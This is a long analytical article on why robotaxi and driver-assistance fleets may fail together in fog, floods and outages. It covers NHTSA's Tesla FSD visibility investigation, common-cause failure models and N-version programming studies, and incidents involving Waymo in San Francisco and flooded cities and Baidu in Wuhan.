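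| Threshold | Degraded minutes missed (of 1,000) | False alarms (in 999,000 good minutes) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 91 | 22,727 | 4% |
| 50 | 252 | 1,349 | 36% |
| 60 | 500 | 32 | 94% |

At a threshold of 40, the fleet detects most of the degraded minutes, but each car has a false alarm about every 44 minutes. Drivers would soon ignore the warnings, and robotaxis would keep slowing down on clear freeways. At 60, a car goes more than 500 hours between false alarms, but the fleet misses half of the degraded minutes. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so to reduce both, engineers need a score that separates degraded minutes from normal ones more clearly.

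The table doesn't show whether different cars miss the same fog. With a threshold of 50, a car misses about a quarter of the degraded minutes. If twenty cars missed independently, the chance of all of them missing the same fog bank would be about one in a trillion. But cars with the same cameras and software will give the same fog similar scores. If a fog bank scores about 45 on all twenty, they will all drive in without slowing. In the extreme case, where the score depends only on the fog, all twenty cars would miss the same quarter of fog banks and detect the rest.

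Real cars would fall between these extremes. A cleaner lens or a different lane would shift the score a little, which matters mostly when the fog is close to the threshold. An operator could give its cars different thresholds so that some would slow down. But the cars would then travel at different speeds in the same fog, which creates a new risk of rear-end collisions.

Carmakers also have good reason to worry about false alarms. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes complaints of "phantom braking" in a group of about 695,000 Teslas. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing in the lane ahead. Many said the braking happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

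NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026. By then, reports had fallen to three for the year. The reported incidents were mistaken reactions to the road, not false warnings of poor visibility, but they help explain why a company might prefer a system that intervenes less often.

### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD provides unusually detailed public evidence on whether customers' cars detect degraded perception. The agency opened it on October 17, 2024, as preliminary evaluation PE24031, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

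On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The case now covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years, and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA learned of all nine from Tesla, media reports, or reports under a standing order that requires companies to disclose certain crashes, rather than from owners' complaints.

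In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it had also narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. A warning that late leaves the driver almost no time to look up, understand the scene and brake.

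Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead in its lane or never detected it, an error that would send a following car into a pileup. The degradation detection also failed, either missing the poor visibility or warning the driver too late. The perception software and the degradation detection presumably relied on the same camera images, so it isn't surprising that they failed together.

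Tesla introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began moving to cameras alone. It started work on an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time, though not necessarily that it would have prevented them. The estimate implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. The agency was concerned about both the original system and the updated one.

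There may be more crashes than NHTSA knows about. Tesla said that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. NHTSA also had six more recent incidents to analyse. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA noted in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

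### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on July 2, contains 24 requests, many of them about the thresholds and delays that determine whether a warning is useful. The agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long FSD then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. For two versions of what Tesla calls its vision failsafe, NHTSA requests the cutoff points and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in missed detections.

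NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a distracted driver is less likely to notice a real one. The agency also questions some of Tesla's public statements, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe such statements have less reason to take over when fog appears.

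The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had given NHTSA earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and asks for the related test records and internal communications. The document isn't public. Electrek argues that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects hazards cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title and NHTSA's interest.

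Tesla's answer to the July letter was due on August 12, 2026. A timeline published in October by Digital Trends (2026) lists the March upgrade but no resulting recall. In late November, the investigation still appeared to be open, and Tesla had apparently not answered publicly.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument is that radar made perception worse. In messages that Electrek published, he wrote that vision had improved so much that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone but said that none existed, which Electrek's reporter disputed.

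Musk's argument has some merit for older radars, which often couldn't distinguish a stopped truck from a bridge. A second sensor that is often wrong can make the combined estimate worse if the software gives it too much weight. But his argument is about finding objects. Even a coarse radar could help detect when the cameras are degraded, because an echo from a moving car that the cameras miss suggests that they aren't seeing well.

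According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. That could preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas, though a fully saturated pixel has no recoverable detail. The technique should help less in fog, which removes contrast before the light reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and for a list of the cars and software versions that use the technique.

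Tesla also relies on its overall crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of roughly 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between airbag-deployment crashes with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Even if this comparison is fair, it averages over all weather. If, for example, one mile in a thousand involved dense fog or blinding glare, and the crash rate there were fifty times higher than elsewhere, the overall crash rate would be only about 5 percent higher than if those miles were as safe as the rest. The average could therefore be good despite a serious weakness in fog.

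Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early-access customers on November 21, 2026. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better avoidance of deep standing water and better speed control in bad weather, but doesn't mention detecting degraded perception. Tesla also says that driver monitoring works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, and that it is less strict in the faster driving profiles. Less strict monitoring could matter in fog, where an attentive driver may be the only safeguard left.

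### What nine crashes can show

The nine crashes are good evidence of a design weakness. NHTSA selected them because visibility was poor, so the presence of glare, fog and dust is not a finding. The missing and late warnings are more informative because they recurred across these conditions. A limitation of the cameras and software that the cars share would explain that pattern, but a fault in one car's camera wouldn't. However, NHTSA hasn't concluded that FSD has a safety defect. The crashes also offer little evidence about ordinary rain or darkness, because the agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that wipers or headlights can overcome.

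Tesla's driverless cars may share the weakness. In May 2025, NHTSA used the same investigation to ask about the driverless system that Tesla was developing from FSD (*Information Request ID PE24031-02*, 2025). According to the version 15 release notes, FSD and Tesla's robotaxis share a vision encoder, the part of the network that converts images into features. A flaw in that encoder could therefore affect both, though Tesla could give its robotaxis additional checks or keep them out of fog.

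NHTSA describes no case in which two Teslas failed at once in the same fog bank or dust cloud. A shared weakness makes simultaneous failures more likely, but it could also cause separate crashes months apart, as individual cars encounter poor visibility.

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate either. Dividing nine by 3.2 million wouldn't give one, because the 3.2 million are all the cars covered by the investigation, and many may never have used FSD in dense fog. The calculation would need the distance driven with FSD engaged in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather. The crash count may also be incomplete, and it excludes every case in which a driver noticed the danger and braked in time.

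As with the Waymos in the closed freeway lanes, investigators can't tell how strongly the failures are correlated without knowing how many other cars coped. For FSD, they would need records from every car that passed through the same fog bank within, say, half an hour, including those whose drivers took over.

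## Why would many vehicles make the same mistake at the same time?

A storm raises the chance of failure for every vehicle in it at once, whether a person or software is driving. Vehicles in one fleet also share parts, data and support staff, and any of these can cause many vehicles to fail in the same storm.

### What vehicles in a fleet share

Cars on the same software release normally run the same model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Cars with the same weights produce nearly the same output when their sensor data is nearly the same. If fog lowers one car's confidence score for a stopped truck to just below the detection threshold, the next car in that lane will probably miss the truck too.

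Different networks can share a weakness if they are trained on the same data. If an operator recorded little freezing fog, every network it trains on those recordings may perform poorly in those conditions, including next year's release and any network that checks whether the cameras are working.

A shared sensor design can cause failures before the software processes anything. Suppose that below −5°C, slush builds up on a lidar window faster than its heater can melt it. Every car with that heater will then lose its lidar on the same cold, slushy freeway, though some sooner than others.

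Engineers usually set the same thresholds for the whole fleet. If the software slows cars only when visibility falls below 80 metres, but their speed is already unsafe at 120 metres, every car will drive too fast in fog when visibility is between 80 and 120 metres. This can happen even if each car measures visibility correctly.

A map error affects only the cars that pass the place where the map is wrong, but it can affect all of them. If a map shows the bottom of an underpass 40 centimetres higher than it is, each car that uses the map to estimate flood depth will underestimate the depth by 40 centimetres.

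A software update can give a whole fleet the same new fault within days. If the fault matters only in heavy snow and the operator releases the update in May, the fault could go unnoticed until November, when every car would already have it.

Cars may also depend on a mobile network for map changes, weather warnings and contact with remote staff. If a storm cuts power to the network's masts in an area, all the cars using them lose these services at the same time, including cars from competing fleets.

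Remote staff can become a bottleneck even when the network works. If 100 cars ask for help at once and ten staff spend three minutes on each request, the last cars wait 27 minutes for a response. Some of them might have needed only a quick answer to get out of a traffic lane.

Nuclear engineers have worked on failures with a shared cause since the 1970s, because one cause can disable a pump and its backups together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "common cause component group" for components with a high potential to fail from the same cause. These components usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. One operator's robotaxis in one city are similar in all four respects.

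### What makes their failures differ

Two cars never receive exactly the same data, and small differences in position can change whether a detector makes a mistake. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran one public detector on 2,000 simulated driving images from each of five cameras spread across 1.2 metres of a car's width. The detector was wrong about roughly 19 percent of objects from the centre camera, counting both missed objects and false detections, but wrong from all five positions for only about 10 percent. About half of the centre camera's errors were therefore absent from at least one other camera, at most 60 centimetres away.

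Two cars in the same storm may also fail at different moments, because many failures are brief. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, modelled how a car overlooks a hazard and then either detects it late or crashes. For a car travelling above 15 metres per second between intersections, they set the average time before late detection or a crash at 0.8 seconds. Slush on a lens can last for many minutes, so it is much more likely to affect several cars at once.

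Cars can also make the same mistake hours apart if something about a location causes it. *Failing to Learn* (2017) suggests linking detector errors to locations, which could reveal problems on tree-lined streets or when driving into the sun. A road that faces the sunset could cause the same error in many cars, day after day.

Traffic also affects what each car can see. A car behind a truck gets spray on its sensors, while a car on an open road avoids the spray but has no tail lights to follow in fog. Lens condition varies too, since one car may have just left the depot with clean lenses and another may have spent six hours on salted roads. Hardware generation, by contrast, divides cars into large groups with the same sensors. If only the older sensors fail in wet snow, the newer cars are safe, but several hundred older ones may fail together.

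These differences between cars don't necessarily reduce the number of failures. Suppose a storm raises the average chance of failure in a fleet of 1,000 from almost zero to 10 percent. About 100 cars will fail whether every car has a 10 percent chance or the 200 dirtiest cars have a 50 percent chance and the rest have none. The differences reduce the risk of a fleet-wide failure only if they keep the average chance of failure low in the worst storms.

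### How correlation changes the number of failures

Let P be a vehicle's chance of failing in a particular storm. P varies between storms, and p is its average. Suppose N vehicles are in the storm and, once the storm has set P, each fails or copes independently of the others. The number of failures, X, then varies for two reasons. Luck determines which vehicles fail within a storm, and P itself changes from one storm to the next:

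Var(X) = E[NP(1−P)] + Var(NP)

The first term equals N[p(1−p) − Var(P)] and the second equals N²·Var(P). Adding them gives:

Var(X) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ], with ρ = Var(P) / (p(1−p))

Here ρ is the intra-storm correlation. It is 0 if P is the same in every storm, and 1 if, in each storm, either every vehicle fails or none does.

Suppose each storm exposes 1,000 vehicles with an average failure chance of 0.001, so one failure is expected per storm. If failures are independent, the variance is about 1, and ten or more vehicles fail in about one storm in nine million. Now suppose that P is 0.1 in one storm in a hundred and zero in the others. The average is still one failure per storm, but ρ is about 0.1 and the variance is about 100. About 100 vehicles fail in each storm where P is 0.1, and none fail in the others.

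The formula multiplies the correlation by N−1, so even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance when there are many vehicles. A correlation of 0.1 roughly triples the variance for 20 vehicles and multiplies it by about 100 for 1,000. A correlation of 0.001, which would be very hard to find by comparing pairs of cars, still doubles the variance for 1,000 vehicles.

The formula leaves out the effects vehicles have on one another. A car that stops in its lane creates a hazard for the car behind it, and each request for help lengthens the queue for remote staff. Both effects usually make failures cluster more than calculated.

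Reliability engineers often use a simpler model, the beta factor, which splits a component's failure probability into an independent share, 1−β, and a common-cause share, β. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of an engineering-software manual, explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. With β at 0.1 in the example above, one storm in 10,000 would disable all 1,000 vehicles, and the other storms would average 0.9 failures each.

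The table compares four patterns that all average one failure per storm among 1,000 vehicles. The last three have a ρ of about 0.1. The beta-factor version has this same ρ, although its worst storm is ten times worse.

| Pattern | Storms with ten or more failures | Failures in the worst kind of storm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 9 million | no especially bad kind |
| P is 0.1 in one storm in 100 | 1 in 100 | about 100 |
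| In 4,500 storms, P is 0.05 in 80 and 0.5 in one | 1 in 56 | about 500 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

So p and ρ alone don't determine how bad the worst storm will be. An operator would need the distribution of P, especially its highest values, and those come from storms too rare to have produced much data.

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in a group. This is convenient for two or three pumps in a power station, where it is reasonable to plan for losing all of them. For a thousand cars, it probably overstates how many would fail together, because differences in position and dirt would usually spare some. It can also understate how often shared failures happen, since it leaves out causes that disable only part of the group. The related alpha-factor model includes these partial failures by estimating what fraction of failure events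 involve one component, two, three and so on, but a fleet of 1,000 would need enough data to estimate 1,000 fractions.

### Why separately written programs still fail together

Using different software in each vehicle would make simultaneous mistakes rare if the programs failed independently. Computer scientists studied a similar idea in the 1980s, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

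Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions written separately need not fail independently. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all programs that programmers might write which would fail on input x. If p is the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use, then the chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on the same input is:

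P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be p², without the added variance. The variance can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence. The two probabilities are equal only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are so hard that half of all programs fail on them, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 5 inputs in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 25 inputs in a million, but here they both fail on 2,500. A majority vote among three programs does not help, because the majority is also wrong on half of the hard inputs. If more than half of all programs failed on each hard input, voting would do worse than a single program.

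The mathematics is the same as for storms, with θ in place of P. A stopped truck in dense fog has almost no contrast, which makes it a hard input for any developer's camera program. Eckhardt and Lee also questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures when the chance of failure varies with the input. The table above illustrates the problem.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended this work in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs that teams write with deliberately different methods. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B, the chance of a joint failure is:

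P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, so A and B can fail together less often than independent programs would if the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B. Littlewood reached a similar result in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for hardware whose chance of failure varies with its operating environment. Radar and cameras are an obvious candidate for such a pair, although their covariance could be negative in fog and positive in wet snow, when slush can cover both.

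The theory shows only that deliberate differences can work this well. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), experimental evidence for the theory is scarce, especially for large populations of programs.

### What happened when researchers tested independence

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more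 and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two joint failures would be expected by chance.

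The students hadn't copied each other, but some had made the same reasoning errors, such as assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. That error caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

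The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. Some supporters of N-version programming still objected so strongly that the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed that calculations which assume independent failures may overstate the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless.

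*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Each of 23 language models wrote a program in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

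Voting among three different programs still removed about two-thirds of the failures. A single program failed an average of 387 tests, while a majority vote among three failed an average of 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. Based on the figures from Ron and colleagues, however, groups of three independent programs would have averaged less than one failure, so correlation accounted for nearly all the failures that remained.

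### Do different perception models fail on the same images?

No one appears to have published measurements of whether different companies' driving systems make the same perception errors. The companies don't publish their models, and their sensors differ, so a researcher couldn't feed one recording to all of them. A fair test would probably need cars from several companies to drive through the same storm close together, with an independent record of what was on the road. Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from research models.

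Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was between 0.71 and 0.74. When they learned from separate sets, it fell to between 0.57 and 0.66, but the networks also became less accurate. Adding a layer to one network or changing how training began made almost no difference.

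When the chance of failure is small, Gottschalk and colleagues approximate the chance that two equally reliable networks both fail as:

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If each of two networks misses one car in 1,000 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both miss the same car about 600 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their errors were independent. We can't estimate the correlation for trucks in fog from simple networks trained on letters, but the formula shows that it has to be low for a second network to add much safety.

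The networks also agreed most on their confident errors. Among the images on which the two had the lowest combined uncertainty, the correlation was at or near 1.0. Such errors would be hard to detect in a car, because checks for low confidence or for disagreement between two networks would miss them. Using different views of the same 3D digit to represent different sensors reduced the correlation more effectively than other changes, but the errors were still not independent. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the networks less accurate.

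Nagao and Machida provide more recent evidence from a driving simulator. Besides moving the cameras, they ran seven public detectors on images from the centre camera. The table gives the average share of objects in an image that both detectors in a pair got wrong. The last column, calculated from the study's results, gives the largest overlap possible if the detectors made errors independently.

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Most expected if independent |
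|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 16% | 4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 15% | 4% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15% | 5% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 10% | 3% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 8% | 3% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7% | 4% |

The three YOLO models are versions of one design, and they shared more errors with each other than with RT-DETR, FCOS or RetinaNet, which have different designs. But they shared about as many with SSD, which also has a different design, so using different designs doesn't guarantee different errors. Every pair in the table made more joint errors than expected if their errors were independent. Even among five different designs, there were 4 percent of objects that all five got wrong. Some of those objects may have been almost impossible to detect in the image, which would make them the kind of hard inputs Eckhardt and Lee described.

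Network design still mattered more in Nagao and Machida's study than in the tests by Gottschalk and colleagues, probably because Gottschalk and colleagues changed only one layer, while Nagao and Machida compared detectors that work in different ways. Those detectors could also have learned from different images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of design. The study uses images from one simulated town and doesn't measure fog or snow separately.

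The studies suggest that cars from two companies would often share fewer errors than two cars from one fleet, but more than if their errors were independent. The overlap should be smallest between systems with different sensors, such as a camera-only car and one with lidar and radar. But there are no public data on how much smaller, and the two cars could still rely on the same mobile network or parts supplier.

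### Are human drivers any less correlated?

Human drivers also fail together, partly because they follow one another into fog. Eckhardt and Lee's argument about programs applies to drivers too, whose failures would be independent only if they found every storm equally difficult. A fleet that reliably slows down in fog could therefore have less correlated failures than the human drivers around it.

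Human drivers' weaknesses, however, vary more than those of cars in a fleet. In a bad fog bank, a third of drivers might go too fast while the others slow down, but if a fleet has a badly chosen threshold, almost all of its cars might go in too fast. Plausibly, human drivers do moderately badly in many storms, while a fleet does much worse in fewer storms. Nobody seems to have measured this for either group.

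Researchers would again need records of both the vehicles that cope and those that fail to find out which correlation is larger. Crashes are too rare to compare, so a better measure might be how many vehicles are going too fast to stop within the distance their drivers can see or their sensors can detect. Roadside cameras and visibility sensors could provide most of the data for human drivers. For automated vehicles, researchers would also need the operator's logs, because a car with good radar may detect a truck well beyond the range of human sight.

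If X of the N vehicles of one type fail in a storm, the share of pairs in which both fail is X(X−1) / (N(N−1)). The average of this share over many storms with the same number of vehicles estimates E[P²]. Subtracting p² gives Var(P), and dividing that by p(1−p) gives ρ. Researchers would do this separately for human-driven and automated vehicles in the same storms and on the same roads.

They would need data from many storms, however. If only one storm in a hundred is bad, as in the earlier example, a study of 100 storms has a 37 percent chance of including no bad ones and finding no correlation. A study would need about 300 storms to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad storm. Operators also take their cars off the road in some of the worst weather, which protects people but removes the most informative storms from the data.

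Even a reliable value of ρ for each group wouldn't show which is safer, because the chance that two given vehicles both fail, approximately ρp + p², also depends on the average failure rate p. If p is much smaller than ρ, that chance would be about the same for human drivers as for a fleet with a quarter of their failure rate and four times their correlation. The fleet's worst storm could still be better or worse than theirs, depending on how P is distributed.

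## What have fleets done so far in storms and other shared conditions?

Many vehicles in the same fleet have stopped or made the same mistake within hours of one another, though seldom at speed in bad weather. The main cases are a power cut in San Francisco, a mass stop of robotaxis in China, several floods, and repeated entries into freeway roadworks. Only the floods involved severe weather, but the other cases are relevant because a storm could also overload remote staff or leave cars standing in live traffic lanes.

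### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the intersection until someone answers.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic signals were out as early as noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and staff took longer to answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

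Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car then drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported at least 63 manual retrievals. In its account of a March 2026 city hearing, SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 cars were there.

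The cars mostly recognised the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings, and Waymo said that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The cars shared a cautious rule about when to ask for help, and they all depended on the same staff.

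A small rise in demand can overload such a system. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Most cars get an answer quickly if 18 requests arrive each minute, but if 22 arrive, the backlog grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait six minutes. Waiting cars also hold up the traffic behind them. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, pointed out on the Stanford CIS website that some robotaxis were blocking others that Saturday. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

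It isn't clear why the requests surged around 5 p.m. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that the scale of the blackout had combined with the cars' caution at fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun also set at about 5 p.m., which may have made unlit signals harder to recognise, but heavier evening traffic could also have caused the surge.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city agencies identified 42 separate incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. In seven incidents, stalled Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Another Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews at two fires, including the one that had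 caused the power cut.

Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo during the power cut. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had reported a similar problem during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called five times and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

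The city's account differs from Waymo's on when the trouble began and how much work it caused. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. SFMTA acknowledged that the city's records weren't designed to measure the effects of automated vehicles, and that the power cut itself caused much of the disruption.

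Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. On Waymo's timeline, the pause would then have started about an hour earlier. This might have helped, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the pause had begun. Cars remain on the street after an operator stops taking passengers, and in this case many had to find a place to park or drive to a depot past the same dark signals.

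Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and staff can mark a region as having a power cut. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that, according to Jain, cars with this information no longer need to contact remote assistance at each dark light. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check on any mistakes the software makes at dark intersections, across a whole district at once.

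### The mass stop in Wuhan

Many of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police attributed the event to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 vehicles, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

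Baidu had more than 500 driverless cars in the city, according to TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'*. If both figures are about right, at least roughly a fifth of the fleet stopped. The share may have been considerably higher among cars on the road, because some of the fleet was probably parked or charging.

"System failure" could mean a broken network connection, a fault in a central server or a bad software update. A perception failure is less likely, because cars spread across a city would not all have met a confusing scene at about the same time. Weather doesn't appear to have contributed.

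The Wuhan stops were more dangerous than those in San Francisco because some happened on fast roads. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars standing in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Some passengers waited for hours. Police and news outlets reported no injuries at the time, but videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

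Of these cases, the Wuhan incident came closest to starting a pileup, because it left stationary cars in front of moving traffic after dark. As a result, China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

### Floods from San Antonio to San Francisco

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. The flood then swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

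The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop after detecting a lane that may be flooded too deeply to drive through. So the fault lay at least partly in how the vehicles responded to what they detected. Perception may also have contributed, because sensors measure water depth poorly and the software may not have had a good estimate. But a cautious planner would have stopped the vehicle because the depth was uncertain.

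Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect, but only one car entered the water in the incident that led to this recall. The filing is therefore evidence of a shared weakness but not of a cluster of failures. If ten of the recalled vehicles had been following the same route, most would probably have slowed down and driven into the water.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. These measures kept cars away from places where Waymo expected floods, but did not change what a car would do if it met deep water elsewhere.

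In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy for the recall and required an amended report. Waymo said it was still developing the remedy.

The interim limits failed in Atlanta within about a month. On May 20, Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, rode in a Waymo that drove through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded. Videos from the same period showed another Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water near its headlights. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, partly because forecasters expected more heavy rain. It also said it was adding software safeguards and limiting access to areas prone to flash floods.

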